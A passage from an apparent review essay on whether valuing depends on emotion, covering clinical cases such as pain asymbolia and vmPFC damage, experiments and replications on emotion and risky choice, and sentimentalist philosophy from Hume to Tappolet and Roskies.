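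Pain asymbolia is the most direct clinical support for the claim that valuing partly consists in affect. Patients still have the sensation of pain, but it no longer matters to them, which suggests that affect normally makes pain bad for the person who feels it. However, these patients are also indifferent to threats, so they may have stopped caring about harm to their bodies in general. In that case, the missing unpleasantness could result from not caring rather than cause it.

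Nobody is sure which brain damage causes the condition. All six of Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, but it often extended into neighbouring areas. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that no later study has replicated the finding. The patient it describes still minded pain despite having lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides.

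### What each condition spares

Few of these studies tested ranking, motivation and evaluative judgement in the same patients, so some of the entries below are tentative.

| Condition | Ranking | Motivation | Evaluative judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia in depression | Mostly spared, though results conflict | Reduced | Little tested |
| Apathy | Consistent as far as is known, but effort counts for more | Reduced, especially for small rewards | Little tested; KD knew he had changed but showed little concern |
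| Abulia and loss of self-activation | Little tested | Severely reduced without prompting | Spared in patients who still talk about their goals; otherwise unclear |
| Alexithymia | No worse with known odds, worse with unknown odds | Little tested | Little tested |
| Pain asymbolia | Little tested | Lost or reduced for avoiding pain and threats | Pain no longer seems to matter |

These conditions most clearly impair motivation. Some patients can say what they want to do but can't start doing it, so a person can lose drive and still have goals.

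None of these patients lacks all affect. Depressed people can feel miserable and still enjoy something sweet. People with alexithymia may have strong emotions that they can't name. Patients with abulia may look emotionally flat, but that doesn't show that they feel nothing. People with pain asymbolia have lost their normal reactions to pain and threats, but not necessarily to everything else. Patients with vmPFC damage still get angry about unfair offers. Philosophers can imagine an agent with no affect, but doctors have not found such a person to test.

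## Experiments on how emotions, and efforts to regulate them, change choices

Researchers can provoke a feeling in healthy people, or ask them to calm one, and see whether their choices change, though they can't remove all of a person's feelings. These experiments mainly test whether emotion influences choice. A few also show whether that influence helps or harms the person choosing.

An integral emotion comes from the decision itself, as when Ruth considers the school job and dreads facing a class of teenagers. An incidental emotion comes from something unrelated, such as a sad film she watched the night before. People may have good reason to consult integral emotions, since only these can provide information about the option.

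### Feelings about the options

In most theories of choice, people estimate how good and how likely each outcome is, then pick the option with the best combination. These theories include only the emotions people expect an outcome to bring, as when Ruth counts her expected enjoyment of the school as a benefit. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that people's feelings while deciding also matter, and often conflict with their own estimates of the risk. For example, someone may believe that flying is safer than driving and still be too frightened to board the plane.

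Other researchers see such feelings as a useful shortcut. In *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters call relying on an instinctive reaction to judge a risk the "affect heuristic". If people judge this way, those who like a technology should think it both useful and safe. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others tested this by telling people about either a technology's benefits or its risks, but not both. For instance, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about its risks.

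*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies. The relationship is therefore solid, but it need not come from a feeling, because people could also reason that a well-run industry is likely to be both productive and safe.

People also make choices to avoid feelings they might have later, such as regret. Suppose Ruth can take £45 or toss a coin for a chance to win £100, and each pound she knows she missed bothers her as much as losing 30p. The toss is worth £50 on average, minus her regret at missing the £45 if she loses, which happens half the time. If she takes the £45, she can regret it only if she finds out that the coin would have won.

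| | Take £45 | Toss the coin |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the toss only if she gambles | £45 | £50 − £6.75 = £43.25 |
| She sees the toss whatever she does | £45 − £8.25 = £36.75 | £50 − £6.75 = £43.25 |

Suppose Ruth can either take £45 or gamble. She should take the £45 if she will learn the gamble's result only by gambling, but gamble if she will learn it either way, though the money is the same. In 1996 Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people were more willing to gamble when they expected to learn the gamble's result whatever they chose.

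Ruth could do this calculation without feeling anything at the time, but she may need to have felt regret before. In a 2004 study by Nathalie Camille and others, patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) didn't report regret after a bad gamble or make choices to avoid it. Perhaps people learn to avoid regret by feeling it. Or the damage may have stopped the patients from comparing what happened with what might have happened, which people must do both to feel regret and to avoid it.

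### Prices for holidays and electric shocks

People often pay more than 1% of a prize's value for a 1% chance of winning it, and give up more than 1% of its value to turn a 99% chance into a certainty. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that this pattern is stronger for emotional outcomes. A person who faces any chance of an electric shock can imagine it vividly, and the image is much the same whether the chance is 10% or 60%.

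In the first experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35% when both options were certain, and by 70% when each had only a 1% chance. In other experiments, people said what they would pay for a chance of a $500 coupon, or to avoid a chance of something unpleasant. The table gives typical answers.

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
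| To win $500 towards a European holiday | $20 | $450 |
| To win $500 towards tuition fees | $5 | $478 |
| To avoid a painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| To avoid losing $20 | $1 | $18 |

When the outcome went from unlikely to almost certain, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. The people who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock were apparently paying to stop worrying about it.

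The kiss result did not replicate when laboratories in many countries asked 7,218 people the same question. 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. Rottenstreich and Hsee's shocks were imaginary, whereas *A shocking experiment* (2007) gave people choices between lotteries with real shocks and found that they weighted probabilities much as people do in studies of losing money. It is therefore doubtful that emotional outcomes in general make people insensitive to probability, though people may be less sensitive when they only imagine the outcome.

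### Emotions carried over from something else

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a newspaper-style story about a death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. Those who had read a sad story gave higher estimates, and the increase was as large for causes unlike the one in the story as for similar ones. This suggested that people were responding to their mood rather than to what they had learned from the story.

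Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on decisions, even though both are unpleasant and should have the same effect if mood works through valence alone. They based this prediction on how people appraise events in each state. Frightened people tend to see events as uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people tend to be sure of what happened and feel able to do something about it. People who bring those appraisals to their next decision should be cautious after fear and bold after anger.

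Lerner and Keltner reported four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In the first, people answered questions about how fearful and angry they generally were, then chose how to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would certainly save 200 people, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Fearful people preferred the certain option, while angry people were more willing to gamble. In the second study, 601 people estimated their chances of various good and bad events. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. The fourth study provoked fear and anger instead of measuring people's usual levels, and found the same contrast.

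Lerner, Deborah Small and Loewenstein then tried real purchases, since people might ignore their moods when their own money was at stake. Participants watched a disgusting scene in a filthy toilet, a sad scene from *The Champ* or some pretty fish. Some of them then received a set of highlighter pens and named a price for selling it. Others, called buyers here, chose between the set and various sums of money, which showed what it was worth to them. The Wall Street Journal Classroom Edition (2004) gives most of the average prices:

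| Film | Sellers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | $4.58 | About $3.60 |
| Disgusting scene | $2.74 | Just under $3 |
| Sad scene | $3.06 | $4.57 |

People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. The effect appeared in participants who had watched a film clip of fish, disappeared in those who had watched a disgusting scene, and reversed in those who had watched a sad one. The researchers proposed that disgusted people want to get rid of things and avoid taking on new ones, whereas sad people want to change their circumstances, so they accept less when selling and pay more when buying. Participants were unaware that the film had affected them.

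A sad person in Ruth's position might lose money by selling the pens for $3.06 and later buying them back for $4.57. But the sellers and buyers were different people, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would do both.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

The largest test so far found no effect of emotion on financial risk-taking. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports an online experiment with 7,000 people and a detailed analysis plan published in advance. Film clips had a large effect on how people felt, making them calm, happy, frightened, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. But people who saw a clip took about as many risks with real money as people who saw none, whether the clip was pleasant or unpleasant.

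This is hard to reconcile with a large general effect of mood on risk taking. It tests Lerner and Keltner's idea less directly, because no clip was meant to induce anger alone, and sadness or disgust could have offset any boldness the anger produced. Their prediction about fear, however, was fairly tested and failed.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans. The studies were worth repeating because some of the original results were significant only under a more lenient version of the usual test. In the replication, angrier people were somewhat more willing to gamble with lives in a pandemic, but the correlation was only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. More fearful people were no more cautious than less fearful people.

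Lu and colleagues found that, among people with the same levels of fear and happiness, the angrier ones were more optimistic about their futures. But angry people were often fearful as well (the correlation was 0.54), and fearful people were pessimistic. Without controlling for fear and happiness, angrier people were slightly less optimistic than others, with a correlation of −0.15. Someone known only to have a temper should therefore be expected to be slightly less optimistic than average, even if anger itself makes people more optimistic.

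Lu and colleagues also studied hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, is associated with uncertainty and little control. Under Lerner and Keltner's theory, hopeful people should be pessimistic about events that are neither clearly controllable nor clearly uncontrollable, but they were more optimistic. All these results concern people's usual emotions, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the study that provoked fear and anger, so the results can't show how an emotion affects the person feeling it.

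In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025) provoked emotions in 186 students. One group watched a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy searches an empty corridor. Another watched news reports about "mad cow disease", which can kill people who eat infected beef, and a third watched a film about the Great Barrier Reef. The students then made 25 choices between a lottery ticket and a sum of money, which rose from one choice to the next. The ticket paid £12 if they drew a disc of the right colour from a bag, and the odds were either even or unknown. The sum at which a student switched to the money showed what the ticket was worth to them.

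Both frightening films changed what men thought the tickets were worth, especially when the odds were unknown, but neither had this effect on women. The news reports had the stronger effect. But the students who reported more fear did not value the tickets differently from those who reported less, so fear is a poor explanation even for the effect Masters and colleagues found. With 86 men divided among three films, the result could also be due to chance.

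Earlier studies of mood and risk contradict each other. In experiments with 329 and 524 people, Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024) repeatedly asked participants how they felt during a gambling task and found that they took more risks when they felt worse. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano tested over 1,900 people and found that those who felt better took more risks, although deliberately changing people's emotions had no consistent effect. In both studies, the gambling could have affected people's mood, or something else could have affected both their mood and their gambling.

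Analyses that combine many studies give more support to the idea that fear makes people cautious than the newest experiments do. One analysis of 68 samples and 9,544 people linked fear to greater caution and higher estimates of risk, with a correlation of 0.22. But it included people who were naturally anxious or had anxiety disorders, as well as people whom researchers had frightened. Someone who has been anxious for years may be cautious for reasons that a two-minute film can't reproduce. The results also varied widely. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) collected 114 effects from 26 articles to try to explain why such results disagree.

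One possible explanation is that anger affects men and women differently. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) combined three new experiments with earlier data and concluded that anger unrelated to the decision increases risk-taking more in men than in women. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), they used a game in which players earn money each time they pump air into a virtual balloon but lose it all if the balloon bursts. Angry men pumped more, and earned more than calm men or angry women. Players of this game generally stop too soon, so pumping more tends to raise their earnings. The same anger would have cost the men money in a game where most people take too many risks.

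The effect of sadness on spending has held up better than the effect of fear on risk, though in fewer studies. A replication in a new setting again found that sad people paid more, and the difference was 0.43 standard deviations when its results were combined with the original's. Experiments with mugs found that the endowment effect appeared after pleasant emotions but not after unpleasant ones. This agrees only partly with the highlighter study, in which sadness did more than remove the effect.

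Moods that arise outside the laboratory may affect choices more than moods induced by film clips. Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020) asked people watching American football in a sports bar to make decisions during the commercial breaks. Events in the game changed how happy the viewers were, and their choices changed too, including how much they gave to charity, paid for a product, trusted others and took risks. The viewers couldn't control the game, which makes it a natural experiment, but a touchdown can excite and distract fans as well as make them happy.

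A link between mood and trading doesn't show that the mood came first, because markets also affect how traders feel. In *Emotional Engagement and Trading Performance* (2023), traders' skin conductance followed the changing value of their investments, and how closely it did so helped predict who made money. In *Emotions and market activity*, Gotsman, Noussair and Qu used virtual-reality videos to change traders' emotions before they traded. Prices stayed the same, but market events strongly affected how the traders felt afterwards.

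### Ways to regulate an emotion

People don't simply put up with their emotions. The psychologist James Gross divides the ways of regulating them by the point at which each takes effect, in what is called the process model. Suppose Ruth has to discuss her cancelled holiday with her manager and expects to lose her temper. She has five kinds of option:

- Situation selection: she asks to settle the matter by email.
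- Situation modification: she brings a colleague who keeps her calm.
- Attentional deployment: during the meeting, she thinks about lunch.
- Cognitive change: she tells herself that the manager is desperate for staff and means no harm. This is reappraisal.
- Response modulation: she gets angry but keeps her face still and her voice down. Hiding an emotion like this is called suppression.

The timing of regulation matters because an emotion grows as it unfolds. Reappraisal works on the judgement that produces anger, while suppression starts once the person is already angry. In 1998 Gross showed 120 people a film of an arm amputation. Those who tried to watch it with detachment felt less disgust than people given no instructions. Those who hid their reactions looked less disgusted but felt just as much disgust as the uninstructed group, and some bodily signs of arousal increased.

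Reappraisal also works outside a laboratory, at least for a short time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wang, Goldenberg, Dorison and colleagues (2021) assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to four groups. One learned to interpret the situation differently, for instance by remembering that pandemics end, another looked for something good that could come of it, and the other two served as comparisons. Both kinds of reappraisal reduced unpleasant emotions and increased pleasant ones. Participants may have guessed that they were supposed to feel better, but this is less likely to explain the whole effect because one comparison group also did a writing exercise about their feelings.

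In the same study, people who reappraised were no less willing to take precautions such as staying at home. If fear had been their reason for taking precautions, calming them down should have made them careless. Presumably they lost some of their fear but kept their reasons for taking care. However, Wang and colleagues asked only what people intended to do.

### Loss aversion and arousal

The best evidence that regulation changes choices comes from gambles in which people can lose money. Many people turn down an even chance of winning £15 or losing £10, although it would gain them £2.50 on average. Economists describe such people as loss-averse, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size:

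Value of an even gamble = ½ × gain − ½ × λ × loss

Here λ (lambda) measures loss aversion, and someone with a λ of 1 weighs gains and losses equally. If Ruth's λ is 2, the gamble is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 to her and she refuses. If her λ falls to 1.2, the gamble is worth 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 and she accepts.

Sokol-Hessner, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion*, asked people to choose repeatedly between a gamble and a certain sum. They told people to treat each gamble as if it were the only one for some choices, and for others to think like a trader, who sees each gamble as one of many in a portfolio. The researchers measured skin conductance as people learned the results, and used a more detailed version of the formula to separate loss aversion from a general dislike of risk.

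On average, losing a dollar produced more arousal than winning one, and people with a larger difference in arousal were more loss-averse. When participants thought like traders, both their loss aversion and their extra arousal at losses fell.

The instruction also gave them a good reason to care less about each loss, so the calmer reaction may not have made them less loss-averse. If Ruth plays a gamble to win £15 or lose £10 once, she has a 50% chance of losing, but if she plays it 100 times, she has only about a 2% chance of ending up with less than she started with. She might accept the gambles because she understands this, and sweat less because a single loss no longer matters much.

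Sokol-Hessner and others later gave people either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, to change their arousal without changing how they thought about the gambles. Propranolol reduced people's loss aversion by an amount that depended on their initial loss aversion and on the dose relative to their body size. It didn't make their choices less consistent or change their general attitude to risk. Arousal therefore seems to contribute to loss aversion in at least some people.

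Amygdala damage can reduce loss aversion much further. *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs, 2010) tested two women who had lost both amygdalae. One of them, S.M., isn't frightened by snakes or haunted houses. The women accepted far more gambles with possible losses than similar healthy people did. They still preferred gambles with higher average winnings and responded normally to how risky a gamble was.

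The two patients' choices show that someone can lose one emotional influence on choice and still compare options sensibly, though two cases can't establish what the amygdala does in everyone. Whether the patients chose better or worse depends on the stakes. Someone without loss aversion would make money by taking many small gambles like Ruth's, but might also risk a house on a single gamble.

Loss aversion can change with how a choice is presented, so it isn't a fixed quantity that the amygdala adds to every choice. In one study, 45% of people accepted an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. In another, 78% took the same gamble when asked to choose between it and a certain $0. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, think that people judge a gamble against what they would get by playing safe, and that their feelings about the safe option affect how much gains and losses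 matter. If so, people who like their current situation will care more about what they could lose by leaving it, while people who dislike it will care more about what they could gain.

### Resisting food

Someone on a diet who turns down a bar of chocolate may still want it as much as ever but stop themselves from taking it. Or they may think about their health until the chocolate no longer seems worth having. Self-control works against the desire in the first case, but in the second it removes the desire by lowering the value the person places on the chocolate when choosing.

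Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system*, looked for signs of this difference in 37 people who said they were dieting. In a scanner, the dieters rated 50 foods for taste and for health. They then chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral on both. A simple model of such a choice is:

Value of a food = taste + *h* × health

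Here *h* is how much health matters compared with taste. A chocolate bar with a taste rating of 2 and a health rating of −2 is worth 1.6 to someone whose *h* is 0.2, so they will choose it over a neutral food worth 0. Someone whose *h* is 1.2 will refuse the bar, because it is worth −0.4 to them.

Nineteen of the dieters often refused tasty but unhealthy food, and 18 rarely did. Activity in the vmPFC followed both the taste and the healthiness of the food in those who often refused, but only its taste in the others. Those who often refused also had more activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, when they resisted such food. The researchers concluded that this region helps people control themselves by changing the value signal in the vmPFC.

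On this interpretation, a successful dieter doesn't have a strong signal for chocolate that another part of the brain overrules. But the successful dieters may simply have cared more about health before the experiment, in which case their value signals would reflect health without any effort at control. Hare and others addressed this in 2011 by asking the same people to think about how healthy each food was in some trials but not in others. When people thought about health, they chose healthier food, and their vmPFC activity was more closely related to how healthy the food was.

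Another experiment supports both readings. In 2012 Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues asked people to reduce their craving for foods while deciding what to eat. Activity fell in a part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that tracks value, which looks like a change in value. Activity in the vmPFC didn't fall but had less influence on their choices, so some of the original value signal apparently remained and people acted on it less.

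Which reading is right probably depends on how a person regulates the emotion. Thinking about health and thinking like a trader both change how someone judges an option before they choose, much as reappraisal changes what Ruth thinks of her manager. Suppression comes later and leaves the feeling in place, so it fits much better with the view that control opposes feeling.

Even on that account, reason and emotion need not conflict. A dieter may refuse chocolate because they dread diabetes or look forward to fitting into an old suit. Hare and colleagues measured people's judgments of how healthy each food was, but not whether thinking about their own health affected them emotionally.

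## Philosophical arguments that values depend on emotion

Sentimentalism is the family of views on which values or value judgements depend on emotions. Its usual starting point is David Hume's argument that reasoning alone can't move anyone to act. Hume thought self-control always involves setting one feeling against another, as when a dieter refuses chocolate out of dread of diabetes. Kauppinen (2022) points out in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* that everyone agrees emotions influence what people regard as good or bad. Philosophers disagree about whether emotions are also a necessary part of moral thought.

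### Hume's argument

Hume made the argument in two sections of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, *Of the influencing motives of the will* and *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or infers causes and effects from experience.
2. Comparing ideas affects what people do only by helping them to infer causes and effects.
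3. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't move people who are indifferent to both.
4. So reasoning alone never moves anyone to act.
5. Moral judgements do move people to act.
6. So moral judgements are not conclusions of reasoning alone.

Hume argued that reason alone can't motivate action. Suppose Ruth works out that agency shifts would pay £300 a month more than working on the ward. If she doesn't want the money or anything it could buy, this gives her no motive to switch. Hume also argued that only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, so reason alone can't do that either.

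For Hume, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or makes someone choose means that won't work. If Ruth is angry because she believes someone cancelled her holiday, her anger is unreasonable if nobody did. But Hume did not think it contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments*, Hume's argument has a gap before step 6. Even if reasoning can't motivate people by itself, it might produce a moral judgement that motivates them, and Hume never rules this out. Followers of Immanuel Kant also reject step 1, because they think people can reason about what to do as well as about what is true.

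A further problem with using Hume's argument to show that values need emotion is that he counts so much as a passion. His list includes calm desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, that people notice mainly by their effects. If a desire that people barely feel is a passion, the argument shows at most that people need desires to act. They might not need fear, anger or any other emotion.

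Francis Hutcheson had made a similar argument in the 1720s. He wrote that knowing a hundred is more than one will not move someone without benevolence to help a hundred people, just as it will not move someone with no desire for heaps to pile up a hundred stones. Hutcheson thought people approve of benevolence because of an inborn moral sense. Adam Smith thought instead that we imagine ourselves in another person's place and approve of their feelings if ours match. To correct for bias, we ask whether a well-informed and impartial spectator would share the feeling, as such a spectator might share Ruth's anger at her manager.

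### Emotions as causes of value judgements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) retells a story about a French handyman who spent a day fitting a neighbour's skylight for free, work that would normally have cost more than €600. A few days later the neighbour suggested they take a diving course together for about €150. The handyman said he would love to but couldn't afford it, and the neighbour went alone. Most people who hear this dislike the neighbour and think he behaved badly, and sentimentalists think the feeling explains the judgement.

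The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds the best-known modern version of this view, thinks that gut reactions cause most moral judgements and that people look for reasons afterwards. In one study, students condemned a brother and sister who had sex using two kinds of contraception, and many still condemned them after an interviewer had dismissed every reason the students gave.

In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) doubts that the students had run out of reasons. When the interviewer told one student that the couple could not have a baby, the student answered that the safest sex is abstinence, which suggests that the student was still worried about pregnancy. Later studies found that people rarely keep a moral judgement when they think they have no reason for it. Other experiments made people feel disgusted, for example with a foul smell, to see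 whether they would judge more harshly. Analyses that combine such experiments find little or no consistent effect.

Even a large effect of emotion on moral judgement would do little to settle whether values depend on emotion. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, discusses people who judged an action wrong because a hypnotist had made them feel disgust. If they understand what "wrong" means, they should withdraw the judgement once they learn where the disgust came from. A cause also doesn't have to be part of its effect. Fear can make people overestimate the chance of a plane crash, as Eggers notes, but their estimate is still a belief and not a kind of fear.

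Shaun Nichols has a more plausible causal theory. People learn many rules, and they treat a rule as moral, rather than as etiquette, when they already have an aversion to what it forbids, such as making others suffer. They can then apply the rule without feeling anything. The theory fits the difference between E.V.R. and the two patients with vmPFC damage from infancy, who never learned moral rules properly. But those two also had trouble with planning and other kinds of thinking, so lost emotion may not be why they failed to learn the rules.

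### Judgements that consist in emotions

Jesse Prinz claims that to judge that stealing is wrong is to have an emotion about it, such as anger at a thief or guilt about one's own theft. The emotion comes from what he calls a sentiment, a lasting disposition to feel such emotions about stealing.

An obvious objection is that people can make moral judgements calmly. Ruth can say that tax fraud is wrong without feeling angry about it. Prinz could answer that she is only reporting her disposition to get angry about fraud. But then her opinion of fraud is usually a disposition and only occasionally an emotion.

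Prinz also thinks that an action is wrong if some observer is disposed to disapprove of it, and right if some observer is disposed to approve. The same action can then be both right and wrong. His view also seems to imply that slavery would become right if people came to approve of it, but most of us would say that those people had become worse.

Allan Gibbard's 1990 theory avoids the objection about calm judgement. On this theory, to think stealing wrong is to think it makes sense to feel guilty for stealing and to resent others who steal. Thinking that a feeling makes sense means accepting norms that permit it, and accepting a norm is a tendency to act and feel in certain ways, not a belief about the world. Ruth can accept the norm about fraud without being angry at the time. Her judgement is about guilt and resentment, but she doesn't need to feel either to make it.

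### Values as what merits an emotion

Other sentimentalists start from values themselves rather than from judgements. Franz Brentano proposed an early version in 1889, and John McDowell and David Wiggins developed a related view in the 1970s and 1980s. In general form:

X has a certain value if and only if a certain emotion is a fitting response to X.

On one view, a joke is funny if it merits amusement, and a manager's conduct is outrageous if it merits anger. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert, 2015) contrasts this with the view that things have value because they cause certain attitudes. The difference matters because people can respond wrongly. For example, a whole society could approve of slavery even though slavery does not merit approval.

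Critics complain that the formula is circular. "Merits" is an evaluative word, and it may be impossible to say what amusement is without mentioning that it is a response to funny things. McDowell and Wiggins accept the circularity. They weren't trying to explain value in terms of something else, and they think that understanding the emotion helps us understand the value, and vice versa. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why some things merit anger and others don't.

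Another problem is that people can have reasons to feel an emotion that have nothing to do with value. Suppose a demon will hurt Ruth unless she admires it. She has an excellent reason to admire the demon, but that doesn't make it admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson reply that each emotion presents its object in a particular way, and that only reasons bearing on whether the object really is that way count towards fit. Envy, for example, presents a rival as having something desirable that one lacks. If a colleague gets the promotion Ruth wanted, her envy fits, even if it is unkind and does her no good.

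D'Arms and Jacobson also warn against what they call the moralistic fallacy, which is concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a racist joke, which might merit amusement even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. Yao explains that the mistake may come from using "appropriate" to mean both "morally proper" and "accurate". The warning is also a problem for some sentimentalists. McDowell's view suggests that a fitting emotion is one a virtuous person would feel, which would make fit depend partly on morality.

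However, judging fit by accuracy makes it harder to argue that values depend on emotion. If Ruth's envy fits because the promotion is desirable, then the promotion's desirability does not seem to depend on her envy. Christine Tappolet accepts this consequence and holds that admiration is correct because someone is admirable, not the other way round.

### Emotions as perceptions of value

Tappolet thinks emotions are perceptions of value, so fear reveals danger much as sight reveals colour. People can't simply decide to have either experience, both feel like something, and both present the world as being a certain way.

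Perceptions and emotions can also conflict with what a person believes. A straight stick looks bent in water to someone who knows it is straight, and a passenger can be terrified of a flight they believe is safe. Philosophers call the passenger's fear recalcitrant. Massin, in *The reactive theory of emotions*, uses the name "judgment theory" for the view that an emotion is a value judgement. Recalcitrant fear is a difficulty for this view, because the passenger would be judging the flight both dangerous and safe. On Tappolet's theory, the flight only appears dangerous to the passenger, who judges it safe.

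But nobody thinks it irrational to see a straight stick in water as bent, whereas the passenger's fear does seem a little irrational. A defender could say that we criticise fears and not illusions because people can often retrain their fears. The passenger might answer that they would need no retraining to stop *believing* that the stick is bent or that the flight is dangerous.

Another objection, from Michael Brady, is that fear, unlike sight, needs reasons. If Ruth says she is afraid of a dog, people may well ask why, but nobody asks why she can see it. Her fear is also poor evidence that the dog is dangerous. Tappolet's defenders reply that fear rests on other information, such as the dog's growl, and helps Ruth to see the growl as a reason to keep away.

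A harder objection to answer is that emotions depend on what people already care about. Ruth is sad about a broken vase only if she wanted to keep it. Similarly, the computer models of appraisal must be given her goals before they can produce any emotion. If wanting comes first, emotions can't be the original source of her values, unless wanting is itself a kind of affect.

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni keep the link between emotions and values but drop the comparison with perception. The link appeals, they explain in *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?*, because values help to tell types of emotion apart, make them intelligible and allow us to assess them. They argue that the evaluation lies in a bodily attitude rather than in what the emotion represents. Ruth can believe that a bus is late or merely hope that it is, and only her attitude differs. Similarly, when she fears a dog,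 her body is set to get away from it, and she needn't represent it as dangerous. This makes it easier to see how infants and animals can be afraid. But people with spinal cord injuries still report intense emotions, so the attitude can't require normal feedback from the whole body.

### Reason as a source of values

Kant thought that reason could tell people what to do and move them to do it. On his view, a person tests a principle by asking whether everyone could consistently act on it. Sentimentalists answer with counterexamples. Simon Blackburn imagines credit card companies that make money only from interest and late fees. Not everyone could pay their bills on time, because the companies would go out of business, yet paying on time is plainly not wrong. Prinz gives an example of a wrong act that seems to pass the test. Everyone could kick children to relieve their frustration without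 any obvious contradiction. A Kantian might say that nobody who could ever be weak or helpless can will such a world, but this reply seems to appeal to what people want for themselves, as Hume would expect.

Thomas Scanlon agrees that valuable things call for certain attitudes, but doesn't think our sentiments determine which. On his view, valuing a friendship means seeing reasons to care about the friend and acting accordingly. We may also have reason to feel certain emotions, but the emotions don't create those reasons.

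Michael Smith offers the most direct answer to Hume, arguing that a belief can lead to a motive without a separate desire to start from. Suppose Ruth believes that if she were fully rational and informed, she would want herself to apply for the school job. If she has no wish to apply, her attitudes don't fit together, and a more coherent person would acquire the wish. Prinz objects that someone could admit to being inconsistent and not mind. This is possible, but the person would still be inconsistent. A better reply for a follower of Hume is that the tendency to make one's attitudes coherent is itself a calm passion. The two sides would then nearly agree about how people come to be motivated, and neither view requires people to feel this tendency.

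### Moral judgement after vmPFC damage

Step 5 of Hume's argument says that moral judgements move people. The strict version of this claim, motivational internalism, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it. Roskies (2003) argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* that people with vmPFC damage are counterexamples, because they judge as others do but aren't moved.

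Michael Cholbi replied that patients with ventromedial frontal damage may not hold the moral beliefs they express. They understand moral terms and reason well, but perhaps they reason only hypothetically, the way someone can work out what follows from a religion they don't believe in. Roskies gave a good answer in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006). A patient who accepted only that *if* slavery is wrong, so is selling people could not say whether selling people is wrong. But patients do answer such questions, and they give the usual answers. Cholbi also argued that people who really held such beliefs would act on them. Roskies pointed out that this assumes the link between belief and motivation that is in dispute.

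Her own explanation is that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, which fits the cases of damage in infancy. Similarly, patients with hippocampal damage can't form new memories of facts and events but keep many old ones.

Later experiments, such as the one with the runaway boxcar, weakened the claim that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage make normal moral judgements. Young, Bechara and colleagues found that these patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm someone (*Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, 2010). But the patients still make moral judgements, and they agree with other people about many cases.

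*Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) offers a subtler reply, that the patients are less motivated because they make weaker judgements about what they ought to do. This would save internalism only if researchers could measure the strength of a judgement separately from motivation. Otherwise any failure to act could count as proof of a weak judgement.

The main weakness in Roskies's case is the claim that the patients have no motivation at all to act on their moral judgements. Internalism requires only that a moral judgement produce some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. E.V.R.'s ruined finances and marriages show that his good judgement didn't control his conduct, but they don't rule out that it motivated him to some degree. Patients with vmPFC damage also give up money to reject unfair offers, so a sense of unfairness may still motivate them. There is good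 evidence that people can make moral judgements with too little motivation to live by them, but much weaker evidence that they can do so with none.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths, who typically show little guilt or empathy, seem to offer a test of whether moral judgement depends on emotion. If they can't make genuine moral judgements, perhaps that is because they lack these emotions.

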